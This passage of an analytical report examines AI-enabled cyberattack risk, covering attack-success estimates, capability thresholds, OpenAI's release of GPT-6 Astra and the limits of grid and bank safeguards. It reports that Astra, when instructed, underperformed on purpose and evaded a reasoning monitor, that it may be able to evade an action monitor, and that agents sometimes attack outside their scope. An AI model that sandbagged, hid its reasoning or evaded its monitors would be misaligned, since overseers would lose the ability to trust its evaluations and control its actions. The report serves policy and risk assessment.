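SaferAI's ransomware scenario has one victim per attack. A large blackout might require attacking dozens of sites at once, which makes the calculation much more sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose an attacker needs to control 50 sites and each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success. The 0.3 is illustrative, though it matches a model's success rate on AISI's industrial range.

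If the attacker gets one attempt at each site and the results are independent, the chance of taking all 50 is 0.3 to the power of 50, or about 7 in a billion billion billion. If the attacker can keep trying, success is almost certain. Each site takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.3 attempts, so all 50 take about 167. An AI that attacked all the remaining sites at once would need only about 13 rounds.

About 117 of those 167 attempts would fail, and each failure might alert a defender. If every failure has a chance d of exposing the whole campaign and ending it, the chance of taking all the sites is:

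(p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d))^50

Here p is the chance of success per attempt. The table shows the results for two values of p:

| Assumption | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per site, independent results | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Unlimited retries, no detection | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Retries, and each failure has a 1% chance of ending the campaign | 32% | 72% |
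| Retries, and each failure has a 5% chance of ending the campaign | 0.4% | 19% |
| One attempt using a flaw that works at every site or none | 30% | 60% |

Assumptions about retries, detection and shared flaws affect the result more than doubling the success rate at each site does. With p at 0.3, they can move the chance of success from practically zero to nearly 100%. If there is a 10% chance that all the sites share a flaw the attacker can use, the chance of success with one attempt is about 3%, and almost all of that comes from the shared flaw.

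The attacker must also keep access to the sites until the day of the attack. If access to each site independently has a 95% chance of lasting that long, the attacker has only an 8% chance of keeping all 50. But an attacker who took 60 sites and needed any 50 of them would have a greater than 99.9% chance of keeping enough. The spare sites would help much less if discovering one intrusion led defenders to the rest.

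AI seems to be improving some of these conditions for attackers faster than others. Attackers can easily retry by running more copies of a model, and a model that finds a zero-day in widely used equipment may have found a flaw that many sites share. Models' ability to avoid detection has improved less. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was barely better at it than GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor studying an attack on many sites would therefore learn more from measuring how often failed attempts raise an alarm than from measuring the success rate at one site more precisely.

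### Estimating a loss that has never happened

The most expensive cyberattack on record is probably still the 2017 NotPetya attack. In the GovAI report *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), John Halstead and Luca Righetti estimate that it caused about $10 billion in damage and that WannaCry caused about $1 billion. The Binance theft, at an estimated $6.3 billion, was also smaller than NotPetya. A $100 billion attack would therefore be about ten times larger than any on record.

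Halstead and Righetti think worse versions of the two 2017 attacks could have caused roughly $100 billion in losses. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. These near misses make a $100 billion attack plausible, but they don't show how likely one is.

One approach is to use base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past. If we count 30 years of widespread internet use with no $100 billion attack, the yearly chance could be from zero to about 10% at 95% confidence. One $10 billion attack in the same period suggests a yearly chance of about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 17%.

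An assessor could extend the $10 billion figure to larger attacks by assuming how quickly attacks become rarer as losses grow. If an attack ten times as costly is a tenth as likely, a $100 billion attack happens about once in 300 years, and if it is a third as likely, about once in 90 years. A single attack of NotPetya's size is too little evidence to tell which assumption is right. Base rates also come from a period when attackers had much weaker AI.

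Insurers estimate cyber losses by simulating thousands of possible years. They can use past claims to estimate common losses, but for the rarest ones they have to rely on scenarios. These models work best for ordinary ransomware. For a catastrophe, the result depends on the probability that someone assigns to the scenario. The $3.5 trillion loss in Lloyd's payments scenario equals an expected loss of $35 billion a year if the yearly chance is 1%, but $350 million if it is 0.01%. Insurers care mainly about what they would have to pay, and policies often exclude war, so their models may leave out much of the loss to society.

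The remaining approach is to ask experts. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about worms, malware that spreads by itself between computers. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to write the kind of powerful exploit that NotPetya used. In that scenario, the median estimated chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

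The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and its estimates are hard to reconcile with past losses. If annual losses reach "tens of billions" of dollars after rising at most fivefold, they would be at least $2 billion without better AI. Losses from WannaCry and NotPetya together averaged about $1.1 billion a year over the decade from 2016 to 2025. The respondents may have been right to expect worse, given how easily both attacks could have spread further, or they may have paid too much attention to vivid examples. Most of them had also read an early version of the report, which could have biased their answers towards its conclusions.

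The respondents seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The median expert thought AI would reach the level in the question in 2031, and the median superforecaster thought 2029. After Claude Mythos Preview, Halstead and Righetti called both dates conservative. They found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of similar ability, without safeguards, would already reach that level.

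None of these three methods is good enough alone. Base rates help check whether an estimate is far too high for the recent past, and insurers' models are best for frequent losses. Estimating the risk of a $100 billion attack requires expert judgement, so the most useful estimates show how the result changes with the experts' assumptions.

### Who would make the attempt

The number of serious attempts depends on motive as well as skill. Leading states may already have the skill, but the threat of retaliation appears to deter them outside war. *Tipping the Scales* reports that US intelligence believes Chinese state hackers have prepared access to American infrastructure for use in a major crisis or conflict. For such a state, the chance of war probably affects the number of attempts more than AI does. AI could still make wartime attacks more damaging by reducing the months of planning and thousands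 of hours of labour that sophisticated ones take. Those demands are part of the reason cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

Criminals mostly want money, and a week-long blackout is a poor way to get it. AI will probably increase the number of thefts and extortion attempts before it makes criminals want to black out a region. They add to the risk of a catastrophe mainly through malware that spreads further than they intended.

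Groups that want destruction usually lack the skill to cause it. Halstead and Righetti point out that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of systems. Better security later made this much harder. If AI made it easy again, some people would probably do it. Destructive groups may also gain more from unreliable AI than a cautious state would, because they care less about hitting the wrong target.

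An invented example shows how AI could change which attackers matter most. The last two columns give the expected number of serious attempts at a $100 billion attack each year:

| Attacker | Number of groups | Share able, before → after AI | Yearly chance that an able group tries | Attempts before AI | Attempts after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading states | 5 | 80% → 100% | 0.5% | 0.020 | 0.025 |
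| Criminal groups | 100 | 1% → 20% | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Groups that want destruction | 10 | 0.1% → 5% | 20% | 0.002 | 0.100 |

States account for most attempts before AI, but destructive groups account for more than two-thirds afterwards. With these numbers, destructive groups overtake states once just over 1% of the groups can attack. Their attempts might fail more often than a state's, which would reduce their share of the expected loss. This shift would not happen if an attack still needed patience, money or knowledge of the grid that AI could not supply. Halstead and Righetti's respondents disagreed strongly about two of the relevant inputs, states' willingness to attack and the skill of mid-level attackers.

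Unprompted attacks need a separate estimate, because they hardly existed before AI agents. Their number depends on how many tasks agents perform and how often an agent attacks something outside its scope. Both the number of tasks and the skill behind each attack are rising, so this risk may grow fastest in percentage terms. But an agent pursuing some other goal would have little reason to prolong a blackout. For now, the largest increase in the risk of a $100 billion attack probably comes from people who already want to cause one but lack the ability.

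### Signs of an unsound estimate

An estimate of a large AI attack deserves little weight if it:

- gives the loss from a successful attack without the chance that the attack happens
- uses a model's score on a test as its chance of success against a real organisation
- multiplies the success rates of many sites without considering retries, detection or shared flaws
- gives one number with no range, or calculates the average by multiplying best guesses
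- improves the attackers' AI but leaves defenders and repair crews unchanged
- treats every group with the skill to attack as equally willing
- relies on experts without stating how many there were, which AI models they had in mind and whether any of them were simulated
- doesn't show which assumption, if changed, would alter the conclusion.

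## Setting thresholds and choosing safeguards

AI companies commit in advance to capability thresholds that trigger certain safeguards, because these estimates are too rough for deciding when to hold back a model. A threshold can describe what the model can do or how much loss it could enable.

### Ability or harm

An ability threshold might be "can take over a well-defended company network without help". Testers can check this before release, but the result doesn't show whether an attack would cause financial losses or power cuts. A harm threshold might be "doubles the chance of a $10 billion attack". This is closer to what governments care about, but checking it requires uncertain estimates of attackers' motives and of how well defenders would detect an attack and recover from it.

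OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its cyber thresholds on what a model can do. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. A model is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The thresholds are meant to prevent severe harm, which the April 2025 version of the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

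Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold directly in terms of harm. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition gives no dollar figure, so the company has to judge what counts as severe. The company also uses a lower alert threshold, based on test results, to get some warning before a model reaches the main one.

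The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, set no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating. Anthropic nevertheless withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in 2026 because of the model's hacking skills, as CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes. A company can therefore act without a threshold, but outsiders then have no earlier promise to hold it to.

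The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists cyber offence as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The risk is that a model enables "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure, by making them easier to carry out or increasing their impact. Companies that sign the code set their own risk levels, based mostly on what a model can do, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding.

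### How OpenAI decided on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. That standard requires less evidence than showing that a model has reached the level. It makes sense for a model still in development, because staff would otherwise keep using a possibly dangerous model while they waited for proof.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, including isolated test systems, limited network access and encrypted model files. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cited the Hugging Face attack as another reason for caution,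 although Astra had not taken part in it. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on September 1 and released it two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main evidence, which came from laboratory attacks on real software. Experts supervised the runs for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the browser version used in the test lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

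OpenAI gave less weight to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered from its training. On a replacement test with 20 recent flaws, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two zero-days.

This evidence does not quite match the definition, because OpenAI described successful attacks on two hardened products and the threshold refers to "many" systems. In outside tests, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts gave the model the source code and up to 64 helper agents, which may explain some of the difference. The designation was still sensible, because failing to restrict a model that really was Critical could have caused far more harm than temporarily restricting some customers unnecessarily.

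Outsiders could check Astra's abilities better than its safeguards. Irregular ran its own tests, but OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system because users might not have installed the fixes yet. Four private firms looked for ways around the safeguards and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found some, which the company says it has addressed. That search had access to Astra's private reasoning and the filters' rules, so the outside firms' failure to find any is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

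The final decision was also made inside OpenAI, where leaders accepted the safeguards as sufficient after the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. OpenAI published a summary of the report behind that decision, but the summary doesn't estimate how likely a serious attack is with those safeguards in place.

Another weakness of ability thresholds is that a model could deliberately do badly on the test. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions and hide it. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra underperformed only when told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed unprompted.

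Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. Assessors who compare Astra with later models should check whether "Critical" still means the same thing.

### Why $10 billion may be a better trigger than $100 billion

GovAI argues that the $100 billion grid scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it. An AI that let less skilled attackers cause such a blackout would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, so other thresholds should already have triggered safeguards. AI help for leading states might not change the risk much, because the threat of retaliation already seems to deter them. GovAI suggests that $10 billion attacks may provide more useful thresholds.

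The lower figure is also easier to compare with past attacks, because NotPetya caused about that much damage. John Halstead of GovAI told Transformer, in *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that past losses from cyberattacks don't seem very large overall. OpenAI's threat scenarios for Astra include an intrusion into the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". That is closer to GovAI's suggestion than to the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm.

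The strongest objection to defining thresholds by the amount of harm is that they may be triggered too late. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardened test network, and Astra, released a few months later, succeeded in every run it completed. If a company waits until it can show that a model makes a $10 billion attack likely, the next model may be far past that point. Lowering the figure from $100 billion to $10 billion gives more warning but doesn't remove the problem.

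How much warning is enough depends on how long the safeguard takes to put in place:

trigger horizon = dangerous horizon ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose that a $10 billion attack becomes realistic when models reach a 100-hour time horizon on cyber tasks, and that time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026. The 100 hours and the preparation times below are invented.

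| Safeguard | Preparation time | Horizon at which work must start |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter misuse filters | 1 month | 86 hours |
| Fixing known flaws at utilities | 6 months | 41 hours |
| Buying spare transformers | 2 years | 3 hours |

The best models had passed 3 hours by April 2026. With these numbers, a government that wanted spare transformers in time should already have ordered them, whatever threshold a developer set for its next model. Thresholds are more useful for safeguards that a company can add within weeks. A sudden jump in ability would make every deadline in the table earlier.

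Estimates of harm can help determine which AI abilities matter and how much a safeguard is worth, while tests of those abilities can determine when a developer must act.

### What each safeguard stops

No safeguard covers a whole attack, so it helps to know where each one works and how it fails:

| Safeguard | What it can stop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Most attackers using the newest model | Someone steals a trusted user's account, or an open model catches up |
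| Misuse filters | Requests for help with an attack | Attackers find a new way around them or split the work into harmless-looking pieces |
| Early access for defenders | Attacks through flaws that defenders fix in time | Defenders find flaws faster than they can fix them |
| Separating OT from IT | An intruder moving from the office to the plant | Staff reuse passwords or leave a forgotten connection |
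| Manual operation | A long outage caused by failed or hostile software | The utility has too few trained staff |
| Spare equipment | A long outage caused by physical damage | The attack damages more equipment than the utility can replace |
| Banks' recovery plans | A long failure of payments or loss of records | The attacker has also corrupted the backups |

OpenAI's limits on access reduce how often Astra builds working demonstrations of flaws. It completed 2.4% of these requests with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. Defenders need the demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, but someone who stole a member's account could exploit the same access, so individual members have to turn on extra account security. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a test of a wider range of advanced cyber tasks.

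The misuse filters check conversations in two stages. A fast program looks for anything related to cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a slower AI model reads the flagged text and decides whether to block the answer. Astra also refuses most attempts to trick it (91.5% in OpenAI's tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol). If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the filters would block some of those answers, and repeated attempts could get the account banned.

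To guard against unprompted attacks, OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause its work. The monitor runs while Astra is working, so harm can occur before the pause. AISI found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade such a monitor, but did not have time to test whether Astra would succeed. The monitor can also interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this could include long tasks unrelated to security.

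Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, which offered $100 million in usage credits to more than 150 companies and the US government. The benefit depends on what defenders do with the results. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* warns that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will exploit flaws faster than anyone can develop and install fixes.

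### How long limits on access last

Limits on access to Astra will matter much less once downloadable models catch up, which should happen by April 2027 if AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months holds. AISI made that estimate in July 2026 from the cyber skills of two leading Chinese models. Users can train a downloadable model to stop refusing requests, and its developer can't recall the copies.

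Limits on access are still worthwhile, because four months is enough time to fix many flaws. But installing the fixes can take much longer in OT than in an office. A plant that runs day and night may have to wait for planned maintenance to install a patch, even after testing it. Some older controllers no longer get patches.

Utilities can protect equipment they cannot patch by disconnecting it from the internet, restricting which computers can send it commands and replacing default passwords. An unpatched flaw is much less useful to an attacker who can't reach the device. These measures would have made several of the 2026 attacks harder, and they work whether or not the attacker has AI.

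A utility that relies on manual operation needs enough crews for the scale of the attack. Suppose an attacker disrupts 100 substations and a crew needs two hours to travel to each one and restore it. With 20 crews, the utility finishes in 10 hours. If it has cut down to 5 crews to save money, it needs 40 hours. AI could let attackers reach more sites without hiring anyone, but the utility would still need people and vehicles for each one.

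Spending can be judged by comparing the cost with the loss avoided:

break-even chance of attack = cost of protection ÷ loss prevented

Batteries International reports that the security company Centrii estimates a coordinated attack on the batteries that support the Texas grid would cause $12 billion to $65 billion in damage. Centrii estimates that bringing the batteries up to an industrial security standard would cost $800 million to $2.8 billion. An upgrade that completely prevented such an attack would pay for itself if the chance of an attack during the upgrade's lifetime was above 1.2%, using the lowest cost and highest damage, or above 23%, using the highest cost and lowest damage.

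Centrii's loss estimates may be too high. It says an attack could affect 30 million people and cause losses of $12 billion to $65 billion. At the $143 per person-day implied by GovAI's scenario, all 30 million would have to go without power for about 3 to 15 days to lose that much. Destabilising the grid would not be enough to cause outages that long, because operators would start restoring power within hours. Centrii also advises energy companies on cyber risk, so it benefits if they take the threat seriously.

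### What grid and bank rules require

The North American regulator NERC sets security standards for the high-voltage grid. Companies must control access to important control systems, plan for recovery, and check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have 35 days to install a relevant patch or write a plan for limiting the risk without it. A patch released just after one check could wait 70 days. If the software's maker had taken two months to write it, more than four months would have passed since someone found the flaw, which is at least as long as the low end of AISI's lag.

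The strictest requirements apply to the sites whose loss would matter most. A power plant generally has to supply at least 1,500 MW to be rated above low impact, and most local distribution networks fall outside the standards. This is reasonable if attackers hit one site at a time, but it becomes a bigger weakness if AI makes it practical to attack many small sites, as human hackers did at 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. Hackers also caused the 2015 blackout in Ukraine by breaking into distribution companies.

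The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must report a major incident within 24 hours of learning about it, and when they restore data from backups, they must use systems separate from the ones that failed. Regulators also oversee the most important technology suppliers directly. This oversight addresses one of the main dangers identified in the New York Fed's research, the failure of a supplier that many banks share.

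DORA also requires the most important firms to undergo a realistic simulated attack at least every three years. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon of AI attackers would grow about 200-fold between tests. A bank that passed in 2025 has therefore learned little about how it would cope with AI attackers in 2027, though a three-year gap may have been reasonable for human attackers.

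The United States has relied more on assistance. S&P Global reports that an executive order of June 2 created a central channel through which infrastructure operators can work with the government and AI companies to fix flaws. The order also requires agencies to help community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. This help is useful for small utilities with one IT worker, but emergency coordination is still weak. CSIS points out that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, is supposed to coordinate the response to a major attack but lacks clear authority to direct other agencies. CSIS recommends a physical operations centre, since an attack could also disrupt the agencies' communications.

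### The open letter of August 2026

On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter calling for rapid improvements in cyber defence. Visa and Mastercard were among them, according to the Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". It asks governments to fund protection for essential services and asks AI companies to provide models, money and practical help.

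Some of the letter's advice to organisations fits the evidence well. It recommends fixing the most dangerous weaknesses first, confirming that the fixes work, and protecting systems in other ways if patching would interrupt essential services. The last recommendation matters because rushed updates can cause outages, as American officials said happened that autumn.

The letter is much weaker on commitments. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* notes that it sets no deadlines, binding requirements or amounts of money, which makes a promise to provide "significant funding" hard to check. Several signatories also sell the AI models or security products that the letter urges others to adopt, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

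OpenAI took some follow-up action a week later, when it released Astra with plans to widen defenders' access in stages. Broader cooperation was still under discussion in December. *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) reports that experts at a Washington event, which included an OpenAI representative, called for AI developers and infrastructure companies to cooperate more closely. The signatories could make progress easier to judge by publishing how many utilities and banks they have helped, how many serious flaws those organisations have fixed, and how long each fix took.
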